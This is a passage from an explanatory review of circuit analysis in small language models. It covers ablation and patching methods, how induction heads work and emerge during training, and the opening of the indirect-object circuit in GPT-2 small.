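# Circuit Case Studies in Small Language Models: Induction Heads, Indirect Objects, Greater-Than and Docstrings

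## What a circuit is and how one is traced

Mechanistic interpretability is the area of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well. Nobody programs the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to work it out from the trained network. In circuit analysis, a researcher studies one behaviour at a time, finding the parts of the network that produce it and working out what each part contributes.

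Between 2021 and 2023, four research teams traced circuits in small language models. They studied simple behaviours: repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, naming the person who receives something, picking an end year later than a start year, and filling in an argument name in the documentation of a Python function. All four studies describe a model's internals in the same way and intervene on them with the same few methods.

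### Inside a transformer

The models are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and they predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and how a word is split can depend on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is a single token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without.

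The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which runs through the network at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Because layers only add, a component can cancel something written earlier only by writing its negative. At the end, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers wrote. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts that sum into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

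MLP layers and attention heads do the writing. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a layer of neurons that processes each position separately. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) stress in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that it cannot read information from other positions. Attention heads move information between positions, so they have to bring the MLP layer whatever it needs from earlier in the text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that two of the four studies examine, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for 144 heads in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

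An attention head works in two separable steps. At the current position it computes a query, and at every position up to the current one a key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets, and the shares add up to one. The head then takes a value from each position, weights the values by attention, and writes the mixture into the stream at the current position. In symbols, with $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$:

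$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are used only to compute the attention pattern. They form the QK part of the head, which determines which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV part, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

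Elhage and colleagues found that this split causes errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK part sends attention from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its OV part converts "keep" into a boost for both "mind" and "bay", without information about which preposition attended to it. The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and the team often saw such errors.

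In a model with two or more layers, a head can build on the output of earlier heads, because they have already added to the stream it reads. This is called composition, and it can happen through the later head's queries, keys or values. In query composition, an earlier head's output at the current position changes what the later head looks for. In key composition, an earlier head writes information at some position, and the later head uses that information to find the position. The induction heads in the next section depend on key composition. In value composition, the later head takes information that the earlier head moved and moves it to another position. A chain of value composition behaves like one longer-range head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Query and key composition change the attention pattern itself and do not reduce to a single head in the same way.

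### Two meanings of "circuit"

The term "circuit" came to language models from work on vision. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, either a single neuron or a weighted combination of several, that responds to something recognisable. The paper describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and shows how the network builds them. The weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one are strongly positive at positions that trace out the curve.

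The language-model studies mostly use larger nodes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph of components such as attention heads, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds another, and defines a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In this framework, one can run a circuit by disabling every node outside it, feeding in a sentence and reading off the logits.

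The coarser definition is practical because a model has far fewer heads than features. But a head can carry several unrelated messages, and a diagram with one box per head hides this. Neurons have a similar problem. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Attribution graphs, a method from 2025, returned to using features as nodes, but the four case studies define circuits in terms of components, and this report does the same from here on.

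### Taking a component out

Researchers find the subgraph by intervening on the model and measuring how its output changes. For example, Wang and colleagues use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 5 means that the model gives "Mary" about 150 times the probability of "John" ($e^5 \approx 148$).

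In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to probability because components add to the residual stream, and so contribute roughly additively to the logit difference. The same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Components that raise both names' logits equally also leave the difference unchanged, which is convenient for studying how the model chooses between the names.

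Suppose a small model has only two heads that affect the answer. An early head, A, writes 3 units in favour of "Mary" on this sentence. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is "John", A writes 1. Its average output over many such sentences is 2. A later head, C, reads A's output $a$ and writes $2(a-2)$, twice the difference between $a$ and its average. The logit difference is the sum of the two outputs, $a + 2(a-2)$, which is 5 on the original ("clean") sentence and −1 on the altered ("corrupted") one.

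To see how much depends on A, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with something else and run the rest of the model. Three replacements are common.

| A's output becomes | A writes | C writes | Logit difference | Fall from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (zero ablation) | 0 | −4 | −4 | 9 |
| Its average (mean ablation) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Its value on another input (resample ablation) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 6 |

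So the same head has an importance of 9, 3 or 6. Zero ablation gives a worse score than the corrupted sentence does, because A never writes zero in this model and C's response is calibrated to a usual value of 2. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem in GPT-2 small, where zero ablation gave noisy results, so they switched to mean ablation. A mean keeps what is constant across the reference sentences and removes what varies, so the choice of sentences matters. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

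*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that replacing activations with either zeros or means takes a model too far from any activations it could really have. Resampling, which uses a component's activation from another input, avoids this for that component, but the result depends on which input is chosen.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts mean, resampling and zero ablation on a single scale of doses. The component's clean value is +1, its value on the opposite prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. In the miniature model, mean ablation is a dose of 0, resampling is −1, and zero ablation is −2, which overshoots the opposite prompt's value. In the paper's experiments on real models, the response was nearly linear between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond that range. Two ablation results are therefore hard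 to compare unless the researchers removed the component in the same way.

### Patching in both directions

Resample ablation is one half of a more general technique, activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual version with three runs. The model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores its activations. It processes the corrupted prompt. Then it processes the corrupted prompt again, with one component's output overwritten by the stored clean value. The result is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

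$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the miniature model, putting A's clean output into the corrupted run makes C recompute as well and raises the score from −1 to 5, a share of 6/6, or 1. Putting clean output into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted output into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. For A, noising gives the drop to −1 shown in the table.

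The two directions agree when only one head feeds C, but disagree once there are two. Suppose a second early head, B, behaves like A, producing 3 on the clean sentence and 1 on the corrupted one. C is the only component that reaches the output, and it still produces 5 on the clean sentence and −1 on the corrupted one.

Suppose C works as an AND, writing 5 only if A and B both supply their clean value. Noising either A or B alone drops the score to −1, so noising identifies both heads. Denoising either one alone doesn't change the score, because the other is still at its corrupted value. A researcher who only denoised would therefore find C but miss A and B.

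Suppose instead that C works as an OR, so one clean head is enough. Noising either A or B alone leaves the score at 5, because the other head is still clean. Denoising reveals both heads, because restoring either one in the corrupted run raises the score from −1 to 5.

Heimersheim and Nanda think both arrangements occur in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one acts like an AND, and heads that back each other up act like an OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the case where the contributions sum. Either head alone would then take the score halfway, to 2, and both directions detect it.

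They also point out that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so redundancy is what these methods are most likely to miss. A step-by-step search does a little better than single tests, because once it has permanently deleted head A, head B becomes indispensable and the search keeps it. The finished circuit still contains only one of the two heads, and which one can change between runs.

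Denoising can also mislead. Restoring only C brings the score back to 5, even though the computation also depends on A and B, because C's stored output already reflects their clean values. A successful restoration therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit but doesn't reveal the components upstream of it.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much as the direction of patching, because patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that only register that the answer should be a country.

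The way the input is corrupted also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in a similar word with adding random noise to the word's vector. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise made the effect of the middle MLP layers peak two to five times higher than swapping did. On the Mary-and-John task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping words.

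Their tests also show how much plain patching can miss. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output, but patching one head at a time and measuring the logit difference found only one of them.

### Following one route

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what travels along a chosen route.

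In the first version of the miniature model, with A and C, A's output reaches the logits directly through the residual stream and indirectly through C. If we patch only the direct route with A's corrupted value, A contributes 1 while C still reads 3 and writes 2, so the score falls by 2, from 5 to 3. If we patch only the route through C, A still contributes 3 but C reads 1 and writes −2, so the score falls by 4, from 5 to 1. The two falls add up to the fall of 6 produced by resample ablation.

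In practice this takes four runs. In the first two, the researcher records all activations on the original sentence and on the altered one. In the third, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence, sets the sending head to its value from the altered sentence, freezes every other head at its original value, and records the input that reaches the receiving component. The fourth run uses the original sentence again and changes only that component's input, replacing it with the recorded one. Because the researcher can replace a head's query, key or value input separately, the method also shows which kind of composition links two heads.

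The studies define a direct route differently. Wang and colleagues freeze the heads but recompute the MLP layers, so they count a path from a head through an MLP layer to the output as direct. Hanna and colleagues treat MLP layers as separate nodes, so they can change what MLP 10 sends to the logits without changing what it sends to layer 11.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ contains four paths from input to output, and one can write it with a separate copy of the input for each:

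$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test a hypothesis about which of the four matter, researchers give those the original input and the others a different one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

### Direct effect, total effect and the logit lens

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes its names for the falls of 2 and 6 from the theory of causal inference. The fall of 6 is the total effect, which is everything that changes when the consequences of an intervention spread freely. Ablation measures this effect. The fall of 2 is the direct effect, the part that goes straight from the component to the output. The indirect effect, 4 in the example, is the part that flows by all other routes. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the miniature model's arithmetic is simple, but they may not in real networks.

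One can read off direct effects with little compute and without intervening. Because the final stream is a sum, multiplying a single component's output by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it raises or lowers. This is the logit lens, which McGrath and colleagues credit to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The model rescales the stream just before the unembedding, so McGrath and colleagues hold the scale at its value in the actual run so that the contributions still add up.

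Through the lens, A reads 3 and C reads 2, which together make the 5. (Path patching gave A a direct effect of 2 because it compared A's clean value with its corrupted value of 1. The lens compares it with nothing.)

The lens doesn't show effects that work through other components. A head that only changes where a later head attends may look like noise, even if the whole behaviour collapses without it. The opposite mismatch, where a head's direct contribution is larger than the effect of removing it, has caused more trouble. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a head contributes 0.5 directly to the right answer, but ablating it causes a drop of only 0.2. Changes in later components make up the other 0.3, which researchers call self-repair.

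To trace a circuit, researchers combine these tools, usually working backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues began by path patching every head's direct route to the logits. A few heads had large effects, so they looked at where those heads attended and what they copied. They then patched the routes into those heads' queries to find what guided their attention, and continued this way towards the input. The resulting circuit is a hypothesis that still needs testing as a whole.

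### The four studies

Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could, hoping that patterns found there would recur in larger ones. Hanna and colleagues chose GPT-2 small because path patching takes a lot of compute, and a small model keeps that manageable. A narrow task has a clear right answer and makes it easy to build corrupted prompts that differ from the clean ones in only one way. The fourth study, by Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), took its prompts from Python docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions.

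| Year | Authors | Model and size | Task | Components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Elhage and colleagues | Attention-only transformers, at most 2 layers | Repeating a sequence | Induction heads, working with heads that attend to the previous token |
| 2022 | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 12 heads | Naming the indirect object | 26 attention heads in 7 classes |
| 2023 | Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 12 heads | Choosing a later year | Four late MLP layers, supplied by attention heads |
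| 2023 | Heimersheim and Janiak | Attention-only transformer, 4 layers | Filling in an argument name | Attention heads, one of them with two jobs |

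## Induction heads: predicting what followed last time

The first of the four circuits to be discovered is a pair of attention heads in successive layers. It continues sequences that have already appeared in the text, so after A B … A, it predicts B. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. They named the later head an induction head because it predicts that B will follow A again based on the earlier occurrence, which is a simple form of inductive reasoning.

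### One repeated phrase, step by step

The opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* mentions the Dursleys repeatedly. These models split "The Dursleys" into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the phrase first appears at positions 1 to 4. At positions 51 to 53, the model reads "The", "D" and "urs" again and has to predict the next token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. After this layer, the residual stream at position 4 holds both the current token, "leys", and the previous token, "urs", in separate sets of dimensions. Position 3 likewise holds its current token, "urs", and the previous token, "D".

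In the second layer, the induction head at position 53 forms its query from the current token, "urs". It forms its keys from the dimensions the previous-token head wrote to. The key at position 4 therefore encodes "urs" and matches the query. The key at position 3 encodes "D" and doesn't match, even though "urs" is at that position. So the head attends to position 4, one step past the earlier "urs".

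The head's OV part then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "leys". The choice of position doesn't depend on the identity of "leys", so the same weights work for any pair of tokens. If the current token hasn't appeared before, no key matches, and the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes very little.

The matching step can be put in one line. Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$, written as a vector with a single 1 in it, and let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into their starting vectors. The part of the attention score that matters is

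$$s_{ij} = t_i^T\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^T W_Q^T W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

where "prev" marks the weights of the previous-token head. $W$ is a table of how strongly each current token matches each possible preceding token, and an induction head needs large values where the two are the same. The earlier head's output enters through $W_K$, which makes this key composition.

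### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, nothing has written to the residual stream before the head reads it, so the score is $t_i^T W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E\, t_j$. It depends on the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$, but not on the token before $j$. To attend from "urs" to "leys", the head would need weights that encode "leys" as likely to follow "urs". Training can produce such weights for common pairs, but not for a name that wasn't in the training data. A head can also attend a fixed distance back, but the distance between repeats varies.

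One-layer models still copy, but more crudely. In the one Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to do a significant amount of copying. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on training statistics, and raise their logits. Occasionally this comes close to induction, as when some heads attend from the fragment "R" back to the whole word "Ralph" and then predict "alph".

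Random text distinguishes the two methods because training statistics don't help predict it. When Elhage and colleagues fed the two-layer model the same random series of tokens three times in a row, its induction heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

The two-layer requirement has an exception in theory. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a result that one layer can do the task if the model's width grows exponentially.

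A second way to build the circuit uses query composition. An earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position, 3. The induction head adds one and attends to position 4. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this method in GPT-2, where the residual stream carries information about position. The small transformers in the two papers' own experiments keep position out of the stream, so they can't build the circuit this way.

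Several kinds of head take part in copying or matching and are easy to confuse, so the table shows what each does at the second "urs". The name "duplicate-token head" comes from Wang and colleagues, whose indirect-object circuit uses such heads. The circuit also uses induction heads, but to pass on a position instead of predicting a token.

| Head | Attends to | Contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | "D", just before | The preceding token's identity, for later heads to use |
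| Duplicate-token head | The earlier "urs" | A signal that this token has occurred before |
| Plain copying head | Any earlier token that often follows "urs" in training data | A higher logit for that token |
| Induction head | "leys", just after the earlier "urs" | A higher logit for "leys" |

### The eigenvalue test for copying

To check whether a head copies what it attends to, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices along the head's output path into one, $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Each column of $M$ shows how attending to a particular token affects every logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, so the team needed a way to summarize it.

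They used the eigenvalues of $M$ to test for copying. An eigenvector $v$ is a vector that $M$ only rescales, $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The vector $v$ stands for a weighted group of tokens, perhaps all plural words. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the group raises the logits of those same tokens. A copying head's matrix should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has as many negative as positive ones.

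A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see this. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

copies, because each token raises its own logit by 3 and the other's by only 1. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 2. Swapping the 3s and 1s gives a head that mostly promotes the wrong token, and the eigenvalues become 4 and −2.

The test can be fooled, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Consider

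$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -2\\ 5 & 6\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a head whose eigenvalues are all positive copies on average but may not copy every token.

The same test works on the matching table $W$, where positive eigenvalues mean that the head tends to match identical tokens. When the team plotted every head by its two scores, all the induction heads had strongly positive values for both. The team had picked out those heads for their strong key composition, but that didn't guarantee positive scores. Strong composition only means that the combined matrix is large, and a large matrix can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

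The team later found a bug in the software behind their composition diagram. The corrected diagram shows the same link to the previous-token head, but also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is thus the minimal version, and real induction heads can match on more than one preceding token.

### A definition by behaviour

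Reading weights like this gets much harder once a model has MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. A head counts if it has two properties:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To score prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of attention that went to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. To score copying, they measured how much of the head's direct increase to the logits went to the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sequence. Random tokens matter because a plain copying head can look like an induction head on ordinary prose. In small attention-only models, both scores correlated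 well with weight-based measures.

The definition doesn't specify how a head finds the right token, so GPT-2's position-shifting heads also qualify. Heads meet the definition to varying degrees. None scores perfectly, though Olsson and colleagues saw a clear group far above chance.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this simple account in a comment published with the paper. Redwood's researchers replaced heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one step back avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token avoided about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution to the model's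 predictions unexplained.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much these heads matter to a model's overall use of context. They analysed snapshots of 34 transformers taken during training, with one training run per model. The small models had one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and 200 snapshots each. A "full-scale" series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots per model.

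Olsson and colleagues measured what they call in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Many others use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and whether induction heads drive that in larger models is a separate and more contested question.

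In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window early in training, and then barely changed. At a difference of 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$). The paper's main text puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, although its technical details give 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

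Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump there, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. One-layer models showed none of this. No scheduled change in the training settings seems to explain it. The learning rate was still warming up during part of the small models' window, but the one-layer models had the same schedule.

The final difference of 0.4 nats hardly depends on model size. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, small and large models improve by about the same amount. A constant token-loss difference therefore doesn't show that large and small models use context in the same way, or that a model keeps using the same mechanism as training continues.

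In the Harry Potter passage, the model got much better during the window at predicting "leys" in a later mention of "The Dursleys". It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". The text had used "Mrs" twice before, both times followed by "Dursley", so the model now predicted "D". Olsson and colleagues offer this as an anecdote about one passage. But an induction head would make exactly the Potter error, and a general improvement in the use of context would give no reason to expect it.

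### Building the missing layer into the keys

Two things that appear together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at a position with the key from one position earlier:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ separately for each head, and the function $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at "leys" is almost the same as the key of "urs". This replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head can form in a single layer. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it, and two-layer models might show it sooner.

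Both things happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a late-2026 review of the field, still reports the smeared-key result as part of the standard account.

The experiment also bears on the objection that Olsson and colleagues take most seriously, which is that induction heads and the jump may share a cause. A model may first learn to combine layers during the window, forming induction heads alongside many other mechanisms that need composition, and those other mechanisms could account for much of the jump. But a one-layer smeared-key model makes the jump with no earlier attention layer to build on, so the jump doesn't require general composition. This doesn't settle the question for large models, which have many more heads that could form other mechanisms, and the team tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers.

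### More than 50,000 ablations

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which Olsson and colleagues ablated the heads of their small models one at a time, across training snapshots. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, each evaluated on 10,000 examples. In each, they set a head's output to zero but kept every later attention pattern as it was in the intact model. This measures what the head contributes to the output and to the content that later heads move, but not its influence on where those heads attend. The measurement therefore leaves out a previous-token head's role in guiding an induction head, even though the circuit would fail without it.

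In small attention-only models, from the start of the window to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Removing most other heads increased the difference, probably because the model can often predict the same token either from context or by ordinary prediction. When an ablation damages ordinary prediction, context can contribute more.

The team also recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed over the window. Ablating an induction head moved those losses in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the change.

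Olsson and colleagues found similar results in models with MLP layers but trust those results less. An MLP layer may depend on the outputs of two heads together, or may malfunction because an ablation has shifted its usual input, so the effects of ablating individual heads no longer simply add up. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite effect from the others, and the researchers could not explain why.

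Removing heads one at a time can also understate what they do. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model to label images of handwritten characters from examples given in the same sequence. Several of its eight second-layer heads became strong induction heads. Ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and ablating any other changed almost nothing. But the model reached 98% accuracy with the strongest as its only second-layer head, and did equally well with all the others and not the strongest. The heads can therefore replace one another, as in the OR arrangement described earlier.

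Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims, that induction heads account for some of the token-loss difference and that they account for most of it:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

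The grades for small models seem fair, since ablations and the smeared-key experiment support the same conclusion. The large models had no ablations, and with about 15 snapshots of each, changes that happened at different times can look simultaneous. "Medium" is therefore a generous grade for the claim that induction heads account for most of the effect in large models.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

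Induction heads form abruptly, even though training adjusts weights in small steps. Singh and colleagues traced this to three parts of the circuit that are useful only together: the previous-token head's computation, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer to the output. They identified these parts by holding some of the circuit's computations at their ideal values from the first training step and letting the model learn the rest. The loss fell smoothly from the start when the model had to learn only copying, but it stayed on a long plateau and then dropped suddenly when the model had to learn all three.

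A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let the three parts have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose the circuit's strength is their product, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Training then pushes $a$ up with strength $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three are at 0.1, this push is about 0.01. If $a$ is at 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already at 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. Each part improves slowly until the others are in place, and then they all improve quickly.

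On this account, the window needs no special training data, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports this. It identified the training samples that most influenced induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples inside the window.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) treated the question mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their task, the model sees $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. They simplified the transformer to two attention layers with one head each, plus an output layer. The model stores each layer's result next to its input instead of adding the two. If items and labels are vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, which is 280,000 for $D = 100$.

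They proved that training can move those weights in only 19 independent directions, however large $D$ is. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors leaves their distribution unchanged, so it can't change the average training step either. This restricts each block of a weight matrix to zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity with one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. That leaves 3 adjustable multiples in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

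Of the 19, only three grew large in their experiments, and these three are an induction head:

- $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- $\beta_2$ makes the repeated item attend to the label that follows its earlier occurrence.
- $\gamma_3$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

Training with the other 16 fixed at zero followed nearly the same course, slightly faster. The limit of 19 is proved under the assumptions that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the entire data distribution, but the claim that only three matter rests on observation.

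With only those three free to change, Muşat and colleagues could also prove the order in which they emerge. The output comes first, then the matching, and the previous-token step last. An untrained attention layer averages everything in the context. The right label makes up about $1/N$ of that average, and the output layer learns to use it in a time proportional to $N$. The matching step has a weaker training signal because the first layer is also averaging. This signal shrinks as $1/N^2$, so the matching step takes a time proportional to $N^2$. Once both are in place, the previous-token step follows quickly.

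For long contexts, the total time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs in the context. This proof needs further assumptions, including that all the input vectors are at right angles to one another and that the question is always about the last pair.

Ordinary text gives a different picture. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on web text with various batch sizes $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and context lengths $C$. Induction heads began to form after roughly

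$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates, whatever the size of the model. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about 35%, though each update then contains twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by about 30%. It follows that the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is no constant of language models. Earlier work that Aoyama and colleagues cite found induction heads forming anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

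The two results are compatible because a longer context affects the two settings differently. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the model answers one question per sequence, so extra pairs only add distractors. In ordinary text, the model makes a prediction at every position, and a longer context also contains more repeated pairs to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar conflict with another synthetic study.

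Repetition does seem to be the deciding factor. In their web-text experiments, models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. Yet Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found that models trained on synthetic data easily learned induction with a context of only four tokens. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred.

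## Indirect object identification: heads that pass pointers

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small's induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word that followed the first "John". An induction head would normally predict "went" next, but Wang and colleagues found that the model instead uses these heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Later heads use this pointer to avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

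### The task and the baseline

Each sentence in the task names two people in its first clause and repeats one of them, the subject, in its second. The subject gives something to the other person, the indirect object, whose name the model has to predict. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for the places and objects. Every inserted word is a single token. The indirect object comes first in some sentences and second in others, so a model can't succeed by always picking the name in the same position.

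Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name is the more probable of the two in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability is only 49%, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names.

The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted a prompt as solved only if the right name was the model's top choice, and measured 79.7% accuracy on 300 prompts. This is consistent with the 99.3%, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word first. Accuracy also depended on the object, which researchers usually treat as interchangeable filler. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 75% to 93% of prompts, depending on the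 random sample.

A person could solve the task in three steps: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, and they traced the circuit backwards from the output.

### Which heads write the name

They first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the final "to", using values from a sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few late heads mattered much. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised it, so those last two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

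Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which the team called name mover heads, attend strongly to the indirect object, with an average attention of 0.59. The more a head attends to a name, the more it writes in that name's direction (the correlation is above 0.81). To test whether the heads copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and passed it through each head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

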